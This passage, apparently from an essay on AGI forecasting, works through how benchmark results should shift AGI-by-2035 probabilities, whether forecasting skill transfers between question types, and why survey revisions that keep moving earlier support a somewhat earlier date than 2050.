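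How much a forecaster should update an AGI forecast on benchmark results depends on how closely AGI is tied to benchmarks. A forecaster might initially think fast and slow AI progress equally likely. If the benchmark results of 2025 and 2026 were four times as likely under fast progress as under slow progress, they would raise the probability of fast progress from 50% to 80%.

| | AGI by 2035 if fast | AGI by 2035 if slow | Chance before the results | Chance after |
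|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks closely tied to AGI | 70% | 10% | 40% | 58% |
| Benchmarks loosely tied to AGI | 30% | 20% | 25% | 28% |

Both rows are based on the same evidence and arithmetic. Someone who believes that judgement or learning on the job is the main obstacle can accept that everyone underestimated progress on the benchmarks and still barely change their view of AGI. They should still say what evidence would change their mind.

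There is also little direct evidence on whether forecasting skill carries over from one kind of question to another. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to look at what its most accurate panelists believe on other subjects. This would help, though the accurate panelists may simply be those who were already optimistic about AI. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. When the institute tested an earlier generation of AI forecasters on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market, they did significantly worse. Human forecasters may not have the same weakness, but the result is a reason not to assume that skill transfers.

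The strongest reason to move the surveys' dates earlier is that their errors have kept going in the same direction. If forecasters were using their evidence well, nobody could predict the direction of their next revision. AI Impacts' date has moved earlier in all three surveys since the first, and superforecasters underestimated AI in both 2022 and 2025. Three moves in one direction would happen by chance one time in four, so the AI Impacts record alone is suggestive at best. Together with the institute's results, it makes a date somewhat earlier than 2050 more reasonable, even for someone who trusts the panel. The evidence doesn't show how much earlier, and the forecasters who moved fastest in 2026 had moved in the opposite direction the year before.
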